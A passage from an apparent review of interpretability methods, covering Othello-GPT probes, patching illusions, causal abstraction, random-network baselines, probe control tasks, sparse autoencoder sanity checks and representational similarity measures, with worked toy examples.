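Here owner is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and player is 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Their product is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Computing it is equivalent to the exclusive-or problem, which no linear decoder can solve. The network did represent the board linearly, but the first probes were trained to decode each disc's colour instead of its owner.

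The linear format also made editing easier. To change the owner of a square, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one direction to the activation vector:

h′ = h + αp

Here p is the direction for that square's owner, and α sets the size of the change. The predicted moves changed accordingly. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) made such edits at a single layer and found that a linear probe could recover the board state even from a one-layer model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features.

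### One board or many local rules

These results don't show how the model works out the state of the board. It can't replay the game move by move, because it has only eight layers and a late position may follow fifty moves. In 2024, jylin04 and colleagues argued on the forum LessWrong that the model had learned many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One such rule might be that if a certain square was just played and its neighbour was already occupied, the neighbour now belongs to the player who moved. Nanda and colleagues had also found hints that the model used several different circuits to predict legal moves near the end of a game.

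Local rules and a board representation are compatible, because many small rules could fill in the squares and later layers could use the result. The edits support the idea that later layers use the board, since changing a square in the representation changes the predicted moves. They don't show that the rules always produce one consistent board.

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues proposed two tests that use only a model's outputs. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, the model should allow at least one continuation after one sequence that it rejects after the other. The Othello model trained on random games did well on these tests, but the model trained on championship games did poorly, although both nearly always made legal moves.

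Vafa and colleagues also trained models on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always gave a possible next turn, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained many streets that don't exist. When 1% of streets were closed, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to 67%. A probe could still often read the taxi's current location from the models' activations, so reading a state accurately doesn't guarantee that a model follows the structure that state belongs to.

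In a 2025 follow-up, Vafa's group gave trained models a small amount of new training and looked at which inputs they then treated alike. Othello models tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves, even when the discs were arranged differently. This fits the idea that a model keeps what its task requires, which may be less than the structure a researcher has in mind.

### What ablation and patching show

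Evidence that a network uses the information in its activations comes mostly from ablation and patching. Ablation tests whether the network needs a part, while patching tests whether a part is enough to carry the difference between two inputs.

| Result | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation changes the output | The network needs the part to be near its normal values | The new value may disturb later layers for unrelated reasons |
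| Ablation changes nothing | The network can manage without the part | Another part may have taken over |
| Patching changes the output as expected | The patched difference is enough to produce the change | The change may take a route the network doesn't normally use |
| Patching changes nothing | The difference doesn't reach the output from there | Another part may have cancelled the change |

A small network shows how a backup can hide a part that matters. Its input x is 0 or 1, and h₂ is in a later layer that receives both x and h₁:

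h₁ = x

h₂ = ReLU(x − h₁)

output = h₁ + h₂

Normally h₂ is always 0 and h₁ supplies the whole output. If a researcher sets h₁ to 0, h₂ supplies the output instead and both outputs stay correct, so h₁ looks unused. Patching can reveal this mistake, but only in one direction. Copying h₁ = 1 from the run with x = 1 into the run with x = 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, because ReLU prevents h₂ from going negative to compensate. Copying h₁ = 0 from the run with x = 0 into the run with x = 1 changes nothing. Setting both units to 0 also shows that the network needed one of them.

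In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a large language model, another layer often compensated. They called this the hydra effect. If ablating a single part has little effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use that part.

### States the network never visits

Both interventions can also put a network into a state that no input produces. In the exclusive-or network, for example, setting h₂ to 0 for the input (1,1) creates the activation vector (2,0). The resulting wrong answer shows that the output depends on h₂, but the network's behaviour at (2,0) does not show how it handles its four inputs.

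Patching with real values doesn't avoid the problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, consider vectors that fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1,0) and the second from (0,1) gives (1,1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre.

They also built a small network in which such a state gives a misleading result. The network adds the activations of three hidden units to get a score, and a positive score means class A. The first unit is active for one kind of class A input and the second for another, while all three are inactive for class B. A common way to turn B into A is to add the average difference between the two classes. This edit works on both kinds of class B input, but for one of them the whole score comes from the third unit, which no natural input activates.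 A researcher who only counted successes would report that the edit works perfectly and miss that it sometimes works through a different mechanism.

Grant and colleagues measured three popular kinds of intervention on real models, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. All three moved the activations away from their natural distribution. This shift isn't always harmful, because a change that the next layer's weights multiply to 0 can't affect that layer. To reduce the shift, they added a penalty that keeps edited vectors close to natural ones with the same intended meaning. In a test on a language model, a small penalty brought the vectors closer without making the edits less successful. They warn that this closeness doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

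The same objection applies less to Othello-GPT's results on impossible boards, because the hypothesis predicted a particular set of legal moves for each board and the model's predictions nearly matched it. An accidental pathway could easily flip a choice between two answers, but it would be unlikely to produce the right set of squares for many different boards.

### The subspace illusion

An edit along a direction can be misleading even when edits to single units aren't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes an illusion that can arise when the edited direction combines two others: one that varies with the feature but has no effect on the output, and one that could affect the output but stays dormant on normal inputs.

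Suppose the input x is 0 or 1, and a network computes its output from three numbers:

a = x, which nothing later reads

b = 0, whatever the input

output = t + 2b, where t is a copy of x in another part of the network

The network really uses t, and b contributes nothing. Now a researcher studies only a and b, and patches the direction v = (0.71, 0.71), which combines them equally. The patch changes only the part of the vector that lies along v:

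h′ = h + [(h_source − h) · v]v

In the original run, x = 0 and h is (0,0). In the source run, x = 1 and h_source is (1,0). The patched vector is (0.5, 0.5). Since b is now 0.5, the output is 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, as if x had been 1.

| What the researcher patches | Output (1 would be a full effect) |
|---|---|
| a alone | 0 |
| b alone | 0 |
| Both a and b completely | 0 |
| Only the direction v | 1 |

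The patch uses the difference in a to push b to a value it never has on its own. The opposite patch also works, changing the output from 1 to 0. The researcher would probably conclude that v represents x and that the network uses it, although the network actually computes its output using t.

The table also suggests that a direction is suspect if patching it has a large effect but patching everything around it has none. Patching several directions at once isn't necessarily safer. According to Makelov and colleagues, the illusion can extend to larger subspaces when researchers add directions that hardly vary with the feature.

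In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that an edit isn't necessarily misleading just because part of it lies in a direction that later layers ignore. A network might write a feature along v, changing a and b together, while the next layer reads only b. Part of the feature's true direction would then have no effect on the output. This is a good argument for networks where b varies with the feature on normal inputs. It doesn't apply to the example above, where b never varies, so researchers should check whether the part that produces the effect is active without the edit.

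### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers often want to know whether a network follows a particular algorithm, not just whether one direction affects the output. Causal abstraction makes this question precise by comparing the effects of interventions on the network with the effects of interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) show that the framework covers activation patching, sparse autoencoders, steering and several other methods.

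Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It shows two pairs of objects and asks whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. A natural algorithm first decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two decisions. To test whether a network follows it, a researcher does the following:

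1. Choose a part of the network that might correspond to the decision about the first pair.
2. Run the network on one set of objects, but replace that part with its value from another set.
3. Replace the decision about the first pair in the algorithm in the same way.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree. The share of cases in which they do is the interchange intervention accuracy.

In a small network built by hand, two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Their values are equal only if x₁ and x₂ match, so the decision about whether the inputs match corresponds to the two units together.

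In an earlier experiment, Geiger and other colleagues found no set of units that corresponded to the decision in a trained network until they rotated the layer's axes. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by training it to make the interventions succeed. For this reason, Geiger, Harding and Icard define following an algorithm relative to a class of permitted translations, such as rotations. They acknowledge that a looser class may allow too many claims about representation.

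### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how badly this can go wrong. They proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, linear or not, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the same task, under a few conditions. The main ones are:

- every input produces a different activation vector in each layer
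- every output can be produced from some activation vector in each layer
- the network is large enough to have a part for each step of the algorithm
- the network already solves the task

The proof relies on the activation vector identifying the input. A flexible enough translation can therefore identify both inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce a vector that makes the network give that answer. Because the translation itself computes the algorithm, a perfect score is no evidence of how the network normally works.

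Experiments suggest that the problem arises even when the last condition fails. Some used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". A nonlinear translation perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. It also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to trained models too small to have learned the task. On the task with pairs of objects, the match with an untrained network was above 80%.

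Linear translations gave more sensible results. They came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's performance. The authors found this suggestive but wrote that they couldn't formally justify the intuition that it favours linear representations.

The result is a problem for a pure use view, under which representation was supposed to depend on what the network does and not on the researcher's choice of decoder. To test whether a network uses a variable, a researcher has to intervene on it, which requires a description of how the activations encode it. If any description is allowed, nearly every network counts as using nearly every variable. The usable-format view has the same difficulty with an unlimited decoder.

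The usable-format view isn't sufficient on its own either, as the experiments with tense and phrase boundaries show. To support a claim about what a network represents, researchers need to assume a format so they know what to change, then intervene to show that the change affects the network's behavior. Some researchers now state their assumption about format explicitly. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes linear maps of limited size in its definition of a representation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models' agreement under every corresponding intervention doesn't necessarily show where a variable is represented.

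### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that restricting the translation to linear maps isn't enough to solve the problem. They looked for a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A model following this rule would continue "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

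No competent language model follows this rule, but the researchers found a linear map that made Pythia-1b appear to follow it. The model has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that influences whether the verb is singular or plural. The map linked the two, so that a difference in gender pushed the model towards a different verb. The verb direction is active in normal use, unlike the dormant direction in the subspace illusion, so checking for dormant directions might not expose the mistake.

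The same thing happened with a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, that Llama-3.1-8B represents the carried 1 when it adds. Adding 27 and 64, for example, means carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. If the model represents that 1, replacing it with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to find such a variable using only rotations. The new study allowed a slightly more flexible linear map in two dimensions, and the interventions then worked well.

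Two checks suggested that the success was spurious. The researchers first plotted the activations in the two dimensions. Sums with and without a carried 1 differed along one direction, but the answer changed only along the perpendicular direction. By contrast, for a feature the model does use, such as whether a subject is singular, the inputs already lay in the region that produces the matching output. The researchers then removed both dimensions. Accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% both for the intact model and after removing random dimensions. They add that the model might have compensated for the loss, and that it could still represent the carried 1 in a nonlinear form.

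Testing on new cases is another defence. In the experiment with names, a nonlinear translation trained on one set of names failed on sentences with different names, so it had learned something about the training examples rather than a general way to find the variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that generalization and prediction are the best way to study which translations to allow.

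The strength of the evidence also depends on what the map was trained to do. Distributed alignment search adjusts its map until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions, so success on similar examples is partly a result of that training. Researchers trained the Othello probes only to predict the board state, yet edits based on those probes changed the model's predicted moves correctly. Because the probes weren't trained to produce the right moves, this was a separate test of the hypothesis and is stronger evidence that the model uses the board state.

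## Whether a finding comes from the network or from the method

A linear map can make Pythia-1b appear to choose verbs by the subject's gender, although the model doesn't do this. Researchers can test how easily a method produces false results like this by running it on a system they know contains nothing to find.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time reported parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested each voxel separately without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false alarms when there is no real effect.

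*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Their simplest example is BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for directions in each layer that correlated with whether the review was positive. Without a correction for multiple tests, some correlations counted as significant, and a simple probe also predicted the sentiment with some success.

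A standard correction would remove the correlations. The harder cases are results that are well above chance but no better than those the same method gets from a random network.

### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, which can be uncertain or wrong. Researchers should state which questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest average error:

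L(e) = average over the questions of D(the network's answer, e's answer)

D measures how far apart the two answers are. For a probe, each question is which label goes with an activation vector, the permitted explanations are linear classifiers, and the average error is the share of labels the probe gets wrong.

Researchers should also test the result against a stated alternative. The most obvious alternative is that a network with random weights would have done just as well. To test this, they apply the same method to B random networks with the same architecture and calculate:

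p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

| Property | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | Every layer is better | No layer is significantly better |
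| Part of speech | BERT | Better | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160m | Much better | The final layers are clearly better |

The random networks used for the places kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and a probe on the output of the last random layer accounted for about 38%. Much of the geographic information was therefore already in the embeddings.

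The sentiment result is weaker than it looks because the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, and failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none. The choice of baseline also matters because randomizing every weight tests whether training made any difference, while randomizing all but the embeddings tests what the later layers add to them.

### Probes that learn the labels

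A probe is a trained model, so it may succeed by learning the task instead of detecting something the network has computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by keeping the network the same and changing the labels.

They studied ELMo, an early language model, using 45 part-of-speech labels. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and used that label wherever the word appeared. For example, "dog" might always be labeled a verb and "ran" a preposition. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

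| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added only 0.1 percentage points to accuracy on the real labels, but it let the probe memorize far more. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, this kind of probe scored 93.0% on the random version and 92.3% on the real one. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

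The control shows that high accuracy alone isn't enough to determine whether a probe memorized the labels or used grammatical information. A probe that could have memorized them may still have used grammatical information, so more than 26 points of the linear probe's accuracy may be genuine.

Measuring selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). On an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors, its accuracy was 96.3% and its selectivity was 20.6. By accuracy alone, the second layer seems barely better than the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can easily identify individual words from the untrained network and the first layer, but has to rely more on grammatical information in the second.

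Critics have objected to treating memorization as a fault. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that knowing a language involves a lot of memorization, since speakers have to learn its words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity seemed misleading. Its method, which prompts the language model itself for labels, scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That small gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

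Activations that clearly identify each word make any labelling of words easier to learn, including a random one. A probe's accuracy on random labels therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. Selectivity, which subtracts this accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the real task, is better for choosing between probes on the same layer than for measuring how much a layer represents.

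### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders receive no labels, so they can't learn an association between words and labels as a probe can. Researchers usually judge them partly by whether their features have accurate descriptions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such descriptions depend on anything the network has learned.

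Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder. To score each description, the language model used it to judge which of the marked words in a text activated the feature.

Trained and random networks got similar scores in the larger models, but the gap was wider in the smallest. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

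The control suggests an explanation. A network with random weights still receives a consistent vector for each token, so an autoencoder can find a feature for, say, the word "Tuesday", and a description of that feature will be accurate. Heap and colleagues found that in the trained models, each feature's activity spread over a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in the random ones it stayed concentrated on one or a few. The descriptions of the random networks' features could therefore be correct without describing anything the networks had learned to compute.

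Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each direction in the dictionary had to stay close to its random starting point. These are the scores of partly random and fully trained autoencoders:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations accounted for | 0.79 | 0.85 |
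| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting properties from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing chosen facts by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The constraint was fairly loose. A direction could turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, so these autoencoders could still learn something. But they scored nearly the same as autoencoders whose directions could change freely during training.

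Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some directions were active much more often than others, as features are in real text, three of four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the directions, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. All four found mainly the common directions. When all directions were equally common, the best kind recovered 99.9% of them. Autoencoders can therefore recover the true directions, but they can also reconstruct activations well while missing most of those directions.

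### A neuron with three meanings

A description can also fail because it depends on the texts a researcher uses. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examines the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things such as a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or bag. Someone who used only one of these collections would have had a clear but misleading account of the neuron.

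The researchers then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether each set came from the top of a neuron's activation range or from a random draw. They also included sets of the top sentences for random directions.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
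| Random draw | 29 | 14% |

The annotators found patterns less often in the random draws, so they weren't just imagining them. Bolukbasi and colleagues give a geometric explanation. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and have something in common, but the neighbours differ between collections. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

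Some directions did have a consistent meaning. For 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and words tested, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer along the neuron's range in all four collections. Chance would produce far fewer such pairs.

The "neurons" in this study were the 768 entries of BERT's final vector for a sentence, not hidden units in an MLP, where the nonlinearity gives more reason to study each unit separately. The study is therefore a good argument for using varied texts, but weaker evidence against the neurons debated in autumn 2026. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next token and checked that each set of strongly activating prompts came from at least two sources. This makes an accidental pattern less likely, but the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations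 all came from one kind of text.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Researchers can run a method on a random network to test whether it finds something when there is nothing to find. They can also run it on a system they already understand to test whether it finds the right thing. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) did this with the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Atari games console. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

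"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied lesioning and other standard neuroscience methods to a chip running three video games. The lesion study forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 186 transistors stopped only one game, and a careless researcher might conclude from such a result that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor".

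| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their wiring | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Disable one transistor at a time | Transistors that only one game needs | They carry out basic operations that aren't specific to any game |
| Plot tuning curves | Some transistors with strong tuning to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples had no direct role in setting the brightness |
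| Correlate pairs of transistors | Weak correlations between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in brains | What the transistors compute together |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differed between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predict one region's activity from another's past | The registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results | The influence in the opposite direction during Pitfall |
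| Reduce all the activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip uses these signals to process instructions |

Several of these findings are true. The chip does have a clock, for example, and the registers do influence the accumulator. But a student of electrical engineering would explain the chip by describing how it fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, and none of the methods led to that explanation.

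The experiment is harsh in that each game used many parts of the chip at once, and the recordings covered only the first seconds after it started. Jonas and Kording write that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Neural network researchers can usually choose inputs that isolate one operation, such as adding two numbers.

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues that trained networks are better than a chip for testing neuroscience methods because they have more in common with brains. A later journal paper, summarized in Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, makes the same case. Lindsay proposes that researchers apply a method to a network, form a hypothesis about how the network works, and test it with a new experiment. They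 don't need to know the answer beforehand, which Lindsay considers an advantage because people who know the answer may credit the method with finding it when their own knowledge guided them.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

A hypothesis can pass an experiment that a rival would also have passed. Statisticians call a problem identifiable if the available evidence allows only one answer. A small network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how explanations can fail this standard. Its input x is 0 or 1, and both hidden units copy it:

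h₁ = x

h₂ = x

output = 1 if h₁ or h₂ is 1, and 0 otherwise

One explanation of the output is that only h₁ matters, another is that only h₂ matters, and a third is that either unit is enough. A common test sets every unit outside an explanation to 0 and checks whether the outputs stay correct. All three explanations pass this test, and choosing the simplest doesn't help, because "only h₁" and "only h₂" are equally simple. The explanations predict different outputs only when a researcher sets one unit to 1 while the input is 0.

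| Experiment | Actual output | "Only h₁" predicts | "Only h₂" predicts | "Either" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 0, with h₁ set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 0, with h₂ set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, had learned exclusive-or. They tested every circuit in it, meaning every subset of the units and connections that links the inputs to the output, and found 85 that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". Each circuit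 had an average of 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive-or and looking for units that could correspond to each algorithm's steps. They found 159 ways to match steps to units that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

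The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers.

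These totals are probably higher than the number of substantially different explanations. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection, and a circuit has to match only the network's answers, not its exact output values. But neither fact accounts for the two different algorithms that both passed the interchange test.

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem in large models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30% of the features were shared across runs. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

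### How much the random networks undermine

One reply is that many of these findings are true. Random layers scramble their input but keep much of its structure, so parts of speech can be decoded from a random network. On the information view, the network represents them. The mistake is to conclude that it learned to represent them, or that it uses the information. Méloux and colleagues agree that layers that fail their test for parts of speech may still contain the information, and Heap and colleagues accept that a sparse autoencoder may correctly describe a random network's simple computation.

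Testing predictions on new cases and intervening on the network both help remove false findings, but only if researchers choose the cases and interventions well. More questions from Quora would have seemed to confirm that neuron 221 was about songs, and it took text from Wikipedia to expose the error. Intervention tests such as the edits to Othello-GPT's board are harder to pass by accident, because a random network doesn't make legal moves that an edit could redirect. But the partly random autoencoders matched the trained ones on an editing test, and nonlinear maps that are flexible enough have passed interchange tests on random language models.

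Having several explanations may not matter if they agree about every intervention anyone might make. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make identical predictions. But someone who believes that only h₁ matters and sets it to 0 to change the network's answer will fail, because h₂ will still produce a 1.

### Controls that studies report

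A sound study now includes controls for the particular ways in which its method could mislead.

| Possible source of a false finding | Control |
|---|---|
| Chance, after many tests | Correct for the number of tests, and repeat with other random seeds and samples |
| The probe learned the labels itself | Use a control task or shuffled labels |
| The structure was already in the input | Compare with random networks, with and without the trained embeddings |
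| The pattern belongs to one dataset | Test on text from several sources |
| Almost any direction would look meaningful | Score random directions or partly random autoencoders in the same way |
| Another explanation fits equally well | Intervene where the explanations disagree, and report all that survive |

These controls need not take much computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that shuffling labels, rotating a layer's activations or randomizing one block requires no retraining of the model and at most one extra run through the data. The paper does not require them for exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

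In their survey, Barez and colleagues still treat control tasks as the usual baseline for probes. The control in *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten shuffled versions of the labels and three separately trained copies of each model. On one task where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, while the real probes were at least 99.97% accurate. With a gap that large, the probes can't have learned the labels by themselves.

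The right control depends on the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from earlier in the reasoning, so a probe could have done well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. The average margin was 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

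## Whether similar activations mean similar computation

Probes and interventions start from a property a researcher has named, such as the tense of a verb. Researchers can also compare a whole layer's activations with those of another network, or with recordings from a brain, without naming any property. They often treat a high similarity score as evidence that the two systems work in the same way. "Work in the same way" could mean only that the systems give the same outputs, or that they also reach those outputs by the same steps.

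### Comparing networks without matching units

Hidden units have no fixed counterparts in another network or in a brain. Zipser and Andersen compared their network's hidden units with neurons by eye. Researchers now usually give both systems the same inputs and calculate a similarity score that doesn't require matched units.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two systems' tables of distances between responses, as Laakso and Cottrell did with their colour networks.

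Linear regression predicts the activity of each recorded neuron, or of each unit in another network, from a weighted sum of a network's activations. The researcher fits the weights on some of the inputs and scores the predictions on the rest.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is based on covariances, which measure how far two quantities rise and fall together. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, give the linear version:

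CKA = ‖Cov(h, g)‖² / (‖Cov(h)‖ × ‖Cov(g)‖)

Here h and g are the activation vectors of the two layers. Cov(h, g) is the table of covariances between each unit in one layer and each unit in the other, and Cov(h) is the same table for pairs of units within one layer. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the table's squared entries. CKA runs from 0, when no unit in one layer covaries with any unit in the other, to 1, when the two sets of activation vectors have the same shape.

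None of these scores reveals what individual units respond to. Suppose two hidden units copy the inputs, so that h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. Rotating the activation space by 45° gives two new units:

h₁′ = 0.71(h₁ + h₂)

h₂′ = 0.71(h₂ − h₁)

Each unit responded to one input before the rotation, but both units respond to both inputs after it. The distances between points stay the same. For example, the activation vectors for inputs (1,0) and (0,1) are 1.41 apart before and after the rotation. If the next layer's weights rotate to match, the outputs also stay the same. Between the two versions, CKA and the correlation of distances are both 1, and a regression predicts each version perfectly from the other.

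With ordinary distances, RSA can give two networks a perfect score even if one has a separate unit for each feature and the other mixes all the features across its units. Other distance measures can make RSA a little more sensitive to such differences. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann et al., 2026), a study of vision networks and human brain scans, uses 1 minus the correlation between two responses, which a rotation can change.

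### A score that depends on an ignored input

A more serious problem is that the scores give most weight to whatever varies most, whether or not the network uses it. Consider a network, A, with two inputs that are each 0 or 1:

h₁ = x₁

h₂ = c × x₂

output = h₁

With c = 10, changing x₂ moves the activation vector by a squared distance of 100, while changing x₁ moves it by 1. x₂ accounts for 99% of the variance in the hidden layer, but the output does not depend on x₂.

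Network B has the hidden units 10x₁ and x₂, and divides the first by 10 to output x₁, so it always gives the same output as A. Network C has the same hidden units as A, but divides the second by 10 to output x₂.

| Pair | Same outputs? | Correlation of squared distances | CKA | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | −0.48 | 0.02 | Perfect both ways |
| A and C | No | 1 | 1 | Perfect both ways |

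Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) can give low similarity scores to networks that compute the same thing and perfect scores to networks that compute different things. Regression can't distinguish networks that compute the same thing from networks that don't, because it rescales each unit freely.

Rescaling every unit to the same variance before the comparison would correct the result for A and B. But the problem would return if a network had 100 units that each copied x₂, since changing x₂ would again move the activation vector by a squared distance of 100. Rescaling also can't separate A from C, because their hidden activations are already the same.

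### The same function with almost any arrangement

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how general the problem is in networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Such a network multiplies its input x by two tables of weights:

output = W₂W₁x

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations from W₁x to QW₁x but leaves the output W₂W₁x unchanged, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. Q can be a rotation, but it can also stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes the distances between activations.

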